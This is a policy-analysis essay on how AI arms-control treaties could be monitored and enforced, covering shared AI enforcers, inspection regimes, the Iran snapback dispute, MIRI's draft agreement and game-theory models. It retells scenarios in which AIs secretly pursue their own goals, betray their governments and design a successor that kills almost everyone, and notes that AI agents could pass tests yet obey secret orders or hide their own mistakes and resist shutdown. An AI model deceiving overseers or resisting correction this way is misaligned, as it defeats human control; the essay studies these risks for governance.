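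Until then, the signatories use cruder methods that inspectors can check in person. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that AI can't be trained on them. Inspectors from several countries stay at the sites, while intelligence agencies hunt for hidden chips and hope these make up less than 5% of the total. Only 13% of computing power had been serving outside users, which limits the disruption, but companies still ration access and the economy is in disarray. The first new chips arrive by spring 2028. By the end of that year, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI development.

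*AI 2027* describes how gradually switching each side's infrastructure to a shared AI could discourage cheating. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of its infrastructure has switched over, it must fight that 30% as well as everything its rival has. The converted infrastructure will also search for any data centres that side has hidden. This protection is weakest at the start and grows as the changeover proceeds.

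Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog saw other gaps. One asked why other countries would sign a treaty they had no reason to believe would be enforced, and whether they would be suspicious of the US for giving up its advantage. Another thought the story neglected the fight over chip factories, which a country might destroy if it would benefit in the long run. A plan that needs a year of chip production is very vulnerable to such attacks.

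### Whom the enforcer serves

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 story, Consensus-1 works and serves for decades as an impartial arbiter between the AIs, but the governments that signed fare worse. Elara-3, acting for the US, helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, whose leaders realise too late that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have betrayed them. According to the story's commentary, the AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, while many world leaders are wrong to trust it.

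In the much worse "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the US and China have armed themselves with AI-designed drones and missiles by 2029, and each country relies on an AI that secretly has its own goals. The two AIs propose replacing themselves with a common successor, supposedly built to want both countries to flourish. They design it together, and the US replaces its chips under international monitoring. The successor, Consensus-1, instead inherits a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. It has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The monitors could confirm that the chips had been replaced, but not what the new system would do.

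Neither story is evidence of how a real enforcer would behave. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, but its authors still chose what happened, and it describes forecasting superhuman AI as an impossible task. The 2026 story's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author doesn't know whether those problems reflect reality or a lack of imagination.

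The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a "Plan A" for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan calls for a deal between all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the US and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group gives something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports.

### What the enforcer must be able to see

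A real shared enforcer would need sensors, a rule for unclear cases, enough force to punish any member, and protection against tampering. Sensors are the closest of these to existing. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, reports that international inspection bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps cameras and seals at declared nuclear sites, and the nuclear test-ban treaty organisation has a monitoring system of 337 facilities. For AI, the series suggests continuous monitoring of computing power, backed up by inspectors' visits.

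AI is harder to watch than nuclear material. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but chips that train medical models can also train models that a treaty forbids. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* notes that nuclear treaties relied on both sides being able to see and count weapons, such as missiles in silos. Bostrom was unsure that monitoring would become cheaper overall, because digital minds might design a weapon and leave hardly any physical trace. Governments have also often preferred not to be watched. AMC Insights (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all.

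Supporters of monitoring reply that AI development still takes a huge number of chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports their estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new centre. To win, a secret project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of that at under 10% in its scenario, too low to be worth trying. One reader objected that a state might gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the treaty would still slow its rival.

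Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many essential verification systems don't exist yet by the project's own assessment, although the scenario has them enforcing a worldwide agreement within about three years. The 99% figure also doesn't help much with the drones in the invented treaty, which could carry a finished AI model on their own small chips.

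### A rule for unclear cases

The enforcer would also have to rule on cases like B's 400 drones, which would need only one software update to become fully autonomous. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes a treaty against superintelligence and acknowledges that it is similarly hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes dealing with this problem in space by putting a superintelligent AI on every probe that leaves the solar system. The AI would enforce a short code, with rules against seizing others' property or destroying the universe, and otherwise leave the settlers alone. The code could stop moral and social progress if it is too broad and too hard to change, but if it is too narrow or too easy to change, people will follow its letter and defeat its purpose. Forethought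 would therefore limit the code to the gravest harms and let legitimate authorities update it, for example after a vote.

A vote doesn't settle much between two states, because if both must approve each change, whichever state benefits from a loophole will keep it open. If the enforcer can instead fill the gaps on its own judgement, neither state knows what it has agreed to. A treaty that covered only things that are easy to count, such as chips in a data centre, would avoid most of these problems. The gradual approach in *Freeing Thucydides* would let states start with such a treaty, but that treaty would not cover the 400 drones.

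### Enough force to punish anyone

Scher describes punishments that could range from sanctions to the destruction of a violator's infrastructure. A deposit might be enough to enforce the drone cap. If the enforcer catches half of all cheating, each state has to deposit something that is worth a little more than 4 points and that it can't take back by force. But a violation that would win the next war is worth more than any deposit. To deter such a violation, the enforcer would need weapons that could defeat a nuclear power, or several at once.

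No state would want to be the first to hand over such weapons. The last to do so would be the strongest in the meantime, and might be tempted to capture a half-armed enforcer. This fear has a long history, which includes the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In *AI 2027*, both sides replace their systems in stages while monitoring each other, which is meant to avoid these problems.

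A state that is far ahead has little reason to take part. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks makes this point about monitoring alone, which would be a much smaller sacrifice for the leader than giving up its weapons. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that the other states will bargain or make threats while they still can. That might prevent the leader from taking everything, though the paper acknowledges that the final division of power could still be very unequal.

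### Protection against tampering

Some country has to house the enforcer's computers, and anyone who could alter its data, software or chips might be able to turn it against the other states. As a partial remedy, the War on the Rocks article proposes requiring laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that reveal any alteration, and to give some of them to a secretariat that the states govern jointly. Joint custody of the enforcer's weights, and chips that can run only those weights, would also make it harder for one state to change the weights secretly.

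These safeguards don't protect against a fault that was there from the start. Forethought warns that if its nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could affect them all. Using several designs would reduce that danger, but each new design could have a flaw of its own. If each design independently had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of ten had such a flaw would be nearly 10%.

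The enforcer might also fail because it has learned to pursue the wrong goals. *AI 2027* points out that a company can write rules for an AI and train the AI on them, but can't check whether the training worked. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precise and narrow duties, and would probably oppose its own proposal without such guarantees. *Freeing Thucydides* requires only that its enforcer be better than the alternative.

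The guarantees need to be stronger when mistakes are harder for states to correct. An enforcer that wrongly took a deposit could pay it back, but one that could defeat all its members would be much harder to correct. If any single state could switch it off, a violator would do so. If every state had to agree, one gaining from the error could refuse. Without any off switch, the members would be stuck with the error. Forethought's stricter standard seems right for an armed enforcer, and nobody can meet it yet.

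## The case for sharing judgement and keeping punishment national

An enforcer that could defeat all its members needs guarantees that nobody can yet give. States can avoid this problem by keeping control of weapons, tariffs and chip exports, and sharing only the work of detecting violations and ruling on them. World Trade Organization rules similarly require a common ruling before an injured country raises its own tariffs. States can refuse to act on the shared body's rulings, which protects them if it goes wrong, but also means the arrangement works only if rulings can change what states do without force behind them.

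### How a ruling organises punishment

Hadfield and Weingast (2013), in *Law without the State*, argue that law can work without a central authority able to punish offenders, though most social scientists assume it needs one. They draw on their earlier model, which has one seller, two buyers and no courts or police. The buyers pay in advance, and now and then the seller gets a chance to save money by delivering something useless to one of them. The buyers can respond only by not buying for a while.

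Suppose the seller charges each of the two buyers 10 for an order and spends 6 on filling it properly, so it earns 4. Cheating one buyer saves it 6. If only that buyer stays away in the next period, the seller loses 4, which is worth 3.6 today with δ at 0.9, so cheating pays. A boycott by both buyers would cost it 8, worth 7.2 today, which is more than it saves by cheating. The threat of a boycott therefore deters the seller only if each buyer is willing to join in when the other is cheated.

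The buyers may not agree on what counts as a wrong. A delivery three days late may be useless to one and fine for the other, and neither can easily find out what the other really thinks. Boycotts also cost the buyers money, since they would do better in that period by buying as usual. To solve both problems, Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that publicly classifies deliveries as wrongful or not and does nothing else. Its rulings give both buyers the same standard and a reason to bear the cost of a boycott. A buyer that ignores a clear ruling reveals that it no longer finds the rulings worth supporting, so the seller expects no more joint boycotts and cheats whenever it can.

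The rulings only have to match a buyer's own opinion often enough to make the boycotts worthwhile. Hadfield and Weingast argue that this requires general and fairly stable rules, so that buyers can predict how the institution will treat new cases. The institution should be neutral and reason in public, and its rulings must be final. They find legal order without central force in medieval Iceland and in California during the Gold Rush.

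In the invented treaty, B gains 2 points by building above the cap for a year. Suppose A's tariffs would take only 1.5 points from B, but two other states, C and D, could each take another point by joining in. They have no quarrel with B, and they have good reason to doubt a report from A's AI. A finding from a body they helped set up would be easier to believe. A ruling could help even if no other states were involved, because it would establish that A's retaliation was a penalty and not a new violation, which might make B's government more willing to accept it.

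The model also has the less attractive implication that the rulings have to satisfy only the parties whose help the punishment requires. If A and C could together hurt B enough, the common body could neglect D's complaints for years and still deter B. But if it lost the confidence of a state whose help it needed, deterrence would fail, however well it treated everyone else.

### Inspection by rivals and inspection by outsiders

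To detect treaty violations, states have tried both inspecting each other and relying on a shared inspectorate. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the US and the Soviet Union banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and each side inspected the other. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead relies on about 100 international civil servants working for an organisation in The Hague.

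The number of parties seems to explain much of the difference. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. States inspected each other directly in 95% of mechanisms in two-party treaties. In treaties with many parties, 47% of mechanisms used inspectors from an institution. A hundred countries can't easily organise inspections of one another, and a neutral inspector's findings are harder to dismiss as politics. However, these figures show only which arrangements states chose, not how well they worked.

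The INF Treaty relied on mutual inspection and had no one to rule on disputes. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the US accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The two governments could argue in the treaty's joint commission, but the commission could not decide who was right, and the US withdrew in 2019. A pact that relied on each state's automated retaliation would also have no one to rule on disputes.

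The Chemical Weapons Convention has neutral inspectors, and any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have tended not to use this right when a great power backs the suspect. For an AI treaty, they suggest automatic triggers, so that unusual computing activity would start an inspection without any state having to accuse another. That would help with detection, but punishment could still fail, as it did when Russia vetoed Security Council action over Syria's chemical weapons.

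A treaty could combine a common inspection body with monitoring by each state. Several Cold War treaties forbade each side to interfere with the other's spy satellites and sensors, and some also banned concealment. All 17 such clauses in the dataset come from two-party treaties, but a larger treaty could include them too, and member states could then check the common body's findings against their own. Staffing the body may be harder, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. The 1997 chemical inspection rules still largely work, but AI changes so quickly that inspectors would need new rules every year or two. AI could do some of the inspecting, but the states would then have to agree on whose AI to trust.

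### The Iran deal's snapback

Diplomats have already designed a nearly automatic punishment. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN lifted sanctions. If Iran later cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore had the Security Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted instead of whether to restore them.

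Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another, as UN News (2025) explains. The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. Continuing the relief therefore required nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so any permanent member could restore sanctions by voting no. Russia and China accepted this arrangement in 2015, when the Council adopted it unanimously.

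Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025. On 19 September the resolution to continue relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months and lost by the same margin. In the view of most of the Council, the sanctions returned that weekend. The reversed veto worked as its designers intended, because two permanent members opposed the sanctions and could not block them.

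But Russia and China refused to accept that the snapback had happened. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," the Russian representative said, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia called the three European countries "chronic violators" of the deal, with no standing to invoke the snapback. China argued that the trouble began when the US abandoned the deal in 2018, and that American pressure "left Iran with no choice but to scale back its compliance". If the snapback was invalid, the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025, and the UN's case against Iran ended with it. China, Russia and Iran all maintain that this happened.

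Britain replied that the rule required only a notification from a participant that believed it had seen significant non-performance. France added that international inspectors had documented Iran exceeding every limit in the deal. On that wording, the Europeans appear to have had the stronger argument. But the wording also shows a weakness in the design, because an accuser's belief was enough to start the countdown, and nobody neutral had to rule on whether Iran was in breach or whether the American withdrawal excused it.

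The dispute then spread to decisions the rule had not made automatic. The Council's committee overseeing the sanctions decides by consensus, and in April 2026 China and Russia apparently rejected the candidates for its panel of experts, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In March they had also blocked the Council's programme of work for the month. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported that the quarrel contributed to the longest delay in the Council's history in choosing the heads of its committees. In September the US proposed extending the experts' mandate and won 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The negotiators had kept the veto out of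 the decision to restore sanctions, but it could still be used to block monitoring of them.

The rule also could not make anyone apply the sanctions. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, the US accuses Russia of repeatedly buying short-range missiles from Iran in breach of the sanctions, and of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026. Western governments and Russia acted on different accounts of what the Council had done in September 2025, so in Hadfield and Weingast's terms there was no single ruling that everyone recognised.

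Faster software would not have prevented this. An AI could have estimated Iran's uranium stockpile more accurately, but the governments disagreed mainly about who had broken the deal first and who still had the right to complain. The designers of an AI treaty could settle some of that beforehand by specifying when one party's breach excuses another's, and by having a finding from neutral inspectors, rather than an accusation, start the countdown. They could also reverse the veto for monitoring, so that inspectors stay in place unless members vote to remove them.

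Such rules would leave less room for honest disagreement, but a determined patron could still ignore them. On 9 September 2026, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the Council. The next day, Russia's envoy said Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A state that loses its vote on a punishment under an automatic rule can still refuse to help carry it out.

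### Two proposals for AI

Two published proposals for governing AI itself divide the tasks of enforcement. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would create an international body to control most of the world's advanced computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. The US and China would run the agreement at first. Neither proposal has government backing.

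| Task | Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The international body and the member states | A technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence agencies |
| Ruling | Members vote, and harsher penalties need broader support | An executive council decides by consensus |
| Punishment | The body cuts off access to AI, a minority of members can switch off chips, and single states can strike as a last resort | Each state uses its own sanctions or, as a last resort, cyber or military force |

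### Off-switches in many hands

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the plan in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It adds an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most advanced chips in a few closely watched facilities, starting with existing large data centres. All AI research above a set amount of computing power would have to take place there, and the limit would fall as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. The organization would monitor everything its AIs did in the outside world and share the resulting technology among its members. It could use advanced AI itself only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences.

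The body would punish a minor violation by cutting off the offender's access to the best AI models. For worse violations it would cut off all advanced models, and finally ordinary computing power as well. A state that kept chips on its own territory could ignore these penalties, so the members would also hold remote off-switches. In the proposal's example, about 30% of members acting together could use them. In an extreme case, a single state could attack a data centre, and the body would build its facilities far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. The off-switches and the option to attack are also meant to protect members from the body itself if somebody captures it.

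The low threshold is meant to prevent what happened over Iran, where two states could protect a third, but it also makes members more likely to punish an innocent state. Suppose there are ten members, and each independently has a 60% chance of recognising a real violation and a 10% chance of seeing one that isn't there. If three votes are enough, the members act on 99% of real violations, but they also punish an innocent state 7% of the time. If they need six votes, they almost never punish an innocent state, but they act on only 63% of real violations. Real governments don't judge independently. Three allies with the same faulty intelligence, or the same grudge, could together shut down a rival's computers.

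The proposal would let members set the threshold higher, perhaps above 50%. The design is still odd, because the body needs broad support to cut off a state's computing power, but a minority of members can switch it off. A group that lost the vote could use the off-switches instead. The percentage also means little in a small treaty. If only the US and China joined, each would be half the membership and could switch off the other's chips by itself.

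The main objection is that a country with a large lead in AI would not put most of its chips under such a system. According to the proposal, the US has more to lose from an uncontrolled race, in which a frightened rival might attack before the US gained a decisive advantage. It also cites the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the coal and steel industries of recent enemies. Six governments signed the community's treaty eleven months after France proposed the idea. But West Germany was disarmed and still partly under occupation, so the precedent may be a poor guide to whether a superpower would give up a lead.

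The author proposes that, if persuasion fails, European states announce in advance which AI developments might lead them to intervene, with missile strikes as the last step. The warnings are meant to alarm analysts and the public in other countries into supporting cooperation. The author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. That doubt seems justified, because a system meant to stop states from attacking each other's data centres would begin with threats to attack them.

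### A council that must agree

MIRI published a draft agreement with fifteen articles in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes an Executive Council, at first made up of the US and China, that governs by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and updates the technical limits. The Technical Body's head can change an important limit in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the Council approves it.

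The agreement sets strict limits on training, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training a model. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that about 30 models had already exceeded more than tenfold by 2025. A run above 10²² needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the technical body can pause it. Owners must move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, together worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice, during which the others can make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

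If one member questions another's conduct, the other has five days to respond. The Council can then arbitrate. If it confirms a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or recommend punishment by the members. Punishment starts with measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans. In extreme cases, a state may use narrowly targeted cyber or military force against a facility that is developing superintelligence. The state must explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the forbidden work stops. The Council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

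The obvious weakness is the consensus rule. If it applies when a founder is accused, either China or the US could block a finding against itself. Snapback avoided this ordinary veto. The draft partly addresses the problem by letting members punish on the strength of "credible evidence" and having both founders promise to keep checking with their own intelligence agencies. The US and China could therefore still act if the Council deadlocked, but each would be judging the other on its own, as in a retaliation pact. The common ruling would probably work best against third countries, when Washington and Beijing were on the same side.

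MIRI gives more attention to the objection that states lack the political will for any of this, and replies that political will can appear suddenly, for example after an alarming accident. It also suggests that states start small, with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then add secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance. Athens and Sparta set aside their rivalry to fight Persia, and Churchill backed the Soviet Union against Hitler despite his lifelong hatred of communism. At its height, the Second World War cost the US more than 40% of its yearly output, so countries will evidently pay a great deal to defeat a threat they take seriously. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is a less clear and less obviously external threat than an invading army, but expects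 the danger to become clearer with time.

The comparison seems right about motive but is a weaker guide to enforcement. Churchill did not have to worry that Stalin was secretly creating another enemy like Hitler, but under the draft agreement the two founders are the countries most able to create what both have promised to prevent. A shared fear would help the two governments to sign, but they would still need a way to detect and punish each other's violations.

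### Agents that refuse to cheat

States could also rely less on punishment if their own AI agents refused to help them cheat. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions unless an instruction would breach a designated treaty. If B's defence minister told such an agent to order parts for 50 drones above the cap, the agent would refuse, and there would be no violation for A to detect. Training these agents would resemble the way AI companies already train models to follow a written "constitution" or specification. The approach might suit many kinds of treaty, because governments may soon use agents for logistics, intelligence and trade as well as weapons.

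The proposal is meant to address several problems with treaties on advanced AI. To check compliance, inspectors would normally have to see what a government tells its AI agents to do, which governments are very reluctant to reveal. If inspectors could establish that the agents refuse forbidden orders, they would have less need to read the orders. An agent that reads a treaty literally might also search it for loopholes, even if its government didn't tell it to. An agent trained to respect the treaty's terms should do this less. Finally, a country that leads in AI could promise to share the benefits later and use agents that would hold it to the promise.

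The payoff table gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose B can still cheat with human staff and older software, but more slowly, so cheating alone brings 4 points instead of 5. Under grim trigger, B then complies if δ is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or about 0.33, instead of 0.5. If the obstruction reduced the payoff from cheating alone to below 3, B would comply without any threat of punishment as long as it expected A to comply. The effect would grow as governments handed more of their work to agents, since fewer people would be left who could do that work without agents.

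The most serious objection is that B could keep a second set of agents that obey every order. The treaty's inspectors would have to look for those, much as they would look for hidden factories. The official agents are also hard to check, because an agent that behaves well in a test may still obey a secret order later. *Treaty-Following AI* makes its case conditional on solving the technical, legal and political problems. But even partial refusal can be useful. If B's best agents ran its factories and supply lines, B would have to run a secret programme without them or build and hide replacements.

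Even honest agents could disagree about what the treaty means. A's agents might count B's 400 human-supervised drones towards the cap while B's agents did not. The proposal suggests either that the agents apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the standard rules of interpretation, or that the states write special rules and appoint an arbitration body. Both states could apply the Vienna rules in good faith and still disagree about the drones, so the agents would need the arbitrators in cases like this. If B rejected the arbitrators' decision and instructed its agents to follow its own reading, A would have to decide whether to retaliate.

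## Which arrangement can sustain more cooperation

So far the weapons cap has been all or nothing, but treaties can require different levels of cooperation. A and B might agree to scrap a tenth of their autonomous weapons or nine tenths. A deeper cut makes both safer but gives each more to gain by cheating. One way to compare a retaliation pact with a shared enforcer is to find the deepest cut each arrangement can sustain. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2020) presents a model that makes this kind of comparison for groups in general.

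### The model, with and without an enforcer

The group has k + 1 members. In every period, each member chooses a contribution x, which lowers its own payoff by x and gives each other member a benefit f(x). The benefit rises with x, but each extra unit of x adds less than the one before. In an arms treaty, x could be the weaponry a state gives up and f(x) the security this brings to each other member.

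Without an enforcer, the members can punish a cheater only by ceasing to contribute themselves, and grim trigger is the best they can do. A member who stops contributing saves x in every period. From the next period on, it loses the k·f(x) that the others used to give it. The largest contribution the group can sustain is the one at which the saving and the loss are worth the same:

x = δ·k·f(x).

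Now suppose that k members contribute and one further party acts as the enforcer. The enforcer contributes nothing but enjoys the benefits of everyone else's contributions. If it spends y on punishing an offender, the offender loses g(y). The enforcer punishes each offence once, and in the next period everyone goes back to contributing. If it ever lets an offender off, all contributions stop for good. An offender saves x and loses g(y), so the largest sustainable contribution is

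x = g(y).

By paying y once, the enforcer preserves a benefit of k·f(x) in every later period. The most it is willing to spend is

y = (δ/(1 − δ))·k·f(x).

The enforcer's main advantage comes from the factor 1/(1 − δ) in this formula. The enforcer weighs a one-time loss against a benefit that never ends, whereas an ordinary member's losses recur every period along with its benefits. The factor rises from 1.33 when δ is 0.25 to 10 when δ is 0.9, so patience (a higher δ) helps an enforcer much more than it helps a group that relies on grim trigger.

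Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if members also stop contributing for a while to make the punishment harsher, this can backfire. A missing contribution hurts the enforcer as much as the offender, and the enforcer will then spend that much less on punishment. Let g′ be the harm done by one more unit of spending on punishment. If g′ is always at least 1, the offender gains at least as much from the weaker punishment as it loses from the missing contributions, so the group does best to leave punishment entirely to the enforcer.

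If g′ is below 1, the group should use what the authors call repentance. The enforcer still punishes the offender, but for one period afterwards the offender keeps contributing while the other members give nothing. The two equations become

x = g(y) + δ(k − 1)·f(x)

y = [δk/(1 − δ) − δ(k − 1)]·f(x).

When g′ starts above 1 but falls below 1 as the punishment grows, the others should cut their contributions only partway.

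Making one member the enforcer is not always worthwhile, because the group loses a contributor. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that total welfare is higher without an enforcer if g′ is at most (1 − δ)/(1 + δk) even for the first unit of punishment. Small, impatient groups with weak means of punishment are the most likely to meet this condition.

### Three states and an enforcer

Suppose f(x) = √x, g(y) = a·y and δ = 0.25, where a is the harm done per unit of resources used to punish. In the original model, g flattens out as f does, but a straight line keeps the arithmetic short.

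For three states alone, k is 2, so x = 0.5√x and each state contributes 0.25. If an outsider becomes their enforcer, k is 3 and δ/(1 − δ) is one third, so the enforcer will spend up to √x. With a = 1, x = √x and each state contributes 1.00, four times as much as without the enforcer. With a = 0.5, repentance works better. The enforcer spends up to 0.5√x, which does 0.25√x of harm, and the offender loses another 0.5√x when the others withdraw. So x = 0.75√x, and each state contributes about 0.56.

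| Group | Contribution if a = 1 | Contribution if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three states, no enforcer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three states and an outside enforcer | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Two states, with the third as enforcer | 0.44 | 0.21 |

With a = 1, the two remaining contributors in the last row each give more than they did without an enforcer, but each one's net payoff falls from 0.75 to about 0.22 a period. The third state, which now gives nothing but still receives the benefits, gets 1.33. Together the three get 1.78, compared with 2.25 without an enforcer. Two states would be unlikely to agree to that. With an outside enforcer, each of the three nets 1.00 if a = 1 and about 0.94 if a = 0.5.

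So the model supports adding an enforcer to the group much more strongly than giving that role to a great power. Until now there has been no outsider to hire, but an AI might be one. AI could also raise a, because g includes the cost and risk of investigating and catching offenders as well as punishing them.

The model represents a retaliation pact less fairly because ordinary members in the model can only withdraw cooperation, whereas real states can also impose tariffs or cut off chips. A pact with strong tariffs should therefore do better than the 0.25 in the first row, though the model doesn't show by how much. According to the paper, the best arrangement would be more complicated if every member could both contribute and punish.

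### What disciplines an AI built to punish

The enforcer in the model punishes only because it wants the contributions to continue. States could instead give an AI fixed orders to punish, and then y would be limited only by the means they have given it. The discount factor would no longer matter, as in the earlier calculation, which required qF > 2 for a penalty F and a detection rate q.

This also changes the advice about joint punishment. Suppose the AI imposes a harm of 0.5 on any offender, whatever happens to the treaty. This alone sustains contributions of 0.50 from each of the three states. If the other two states also withhold their contributions for a period, each state's contribution x satisfies x = 0.5 + 0.5√x, which gives 1.00. Withholding contributions no longer makes the enforcer less willing to punish, because its punishment doesn't depend on them.

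Jackson and Xing (2019), in *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts*, found a similar benefit from combining the two. In their model, people trade both with neighbours and on a wider market. A government catches some of those who cheat on the market and publishes their names, and their neighbours then refuse to deal with them. When government enforcement is cheap, society does best to rely on the market alone, but when it is moderately expensive, a mixture of market and neighbourhood trade is better. False convictions weaken the mixture, and if they become common enough, neighbours stop believing the verdicts and no longer shun the convicted, so deterrence drops suddenly. By analogy, an arrangement in which states add their own penalties to a common ruling needs accurate rulings more than a lone enforcer does.

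An enforcer that doesn't care about the treaty needs someone to watch it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this old problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?" A second enforcer could watch the first, but then someone must watch the second. In an extension of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, each level of enforcers punishes failures in the level below, and the ordinary members punish failures at the top level by no longer contributing. This works because the top enforcers live off those contributions, for example through taxes.

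A government can't threaten an AI in this way if the AI has no stake in the treaty, so the AI's good conduct then depends entirely on how its designers built it. They could give it a stake by training it to want the treaty to last, but it would then also have a reason to conceal its own mistakes and to resist members who wanted to end the treaty.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies agents whose behaviour follows from inherited principles and whom future punishment doesn't deter, so bad principles have to be weeded out. In a simulated farming economy, AI agents trade hops and barley to make beer, and each has a short written constitution that says how much beer to send to humans. Agents that send less can expand faster, so generosity dies out unless generous agents refuse to trade with selfish ones. Chassang proves that finite chains of such rules ("trade only with those who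 share", "trade only with those who trade only with those who share") are not stable. A self-referential rule, under which agents trade only with others that follow the same rule, is stable in a very large population. But in simulations with language models, it held for a while and then collapsed faster than the simpler rule. Agents that shared and excluded others only while they formed a large enough majority kept supplying beer to humans the longest.

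These farmers don't much resemble a single treaty enforcer, but the difference between deterring and weeding out still applies. States would have to find and replace a faulty AI enforcer, which they could do if it held deposits but perhaps not if it held an army. Several AI enforcers could check each other, although Chassang's agents can do this only because each can read the other's constitution before trading.

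### Punishments that everyone would rather skip

The temptation to forgive a violation and start again weakens any retaliation pact. States can counter it by giving an AI fixed orders to retaliate, or by choosing a punishment that the injured side wants to carry out.

In 1989, the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a test of whether a plan would survive renegotiation. Roughly, a plan fails if, at some stage, all the players would prefer to switch to another stage of the same plan. Grim trigger, which ends cooperation permanently after a violation, fails because both states would gain by restoring the treaty.

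A plan with a penance can pass. If B cheats, it must comply for two years while A builds above the cap. B gets 0 and A gets 5 in each of those years, after which both return to 3. A has no reason to cut the penance short. B accepts it if the later years of cooperation are worth enough, which requires 3δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least 0.58. This is slightly more patience than the 0.5 needed under grim trigger. A one-year penance needs 0.67 because it is too mild to deter a less patient state from cheating. The difficulty is political, since B's government would have to keep to the cap while its rival openly exceeded it.

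A shared enforcer doesn't remove the temptation to forgive. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, letting an offender off would save the offender g(y) and the enforcer y, and leave the others no worse off if they agreed to carry on as before. The threat that all contributions will stop prevents this, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite earlier work showing that collapses of this sort fail a test like Farrell and Maskin's. So the members keep the enforcer in line with a threat they would later want to withdraw. Paying the offender's deposit to the injured states would help, because they would then lose money by forgiving.

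### Leaving the cost to others

Treaties with more than two members have another weakness. Suppose B cheats and has four partners, and it takes tariffs from any three of them to make B comply again. Each tariff costs the state that imposes it 0.4, and B's compliance is worth 1 to each partner. A state that joins in nets 0.6, while a state that leaves the tariffs to the other three nets 1. Each partner would therefore prefer to be the one that stays out, but if two of them do, B can keep cheating.

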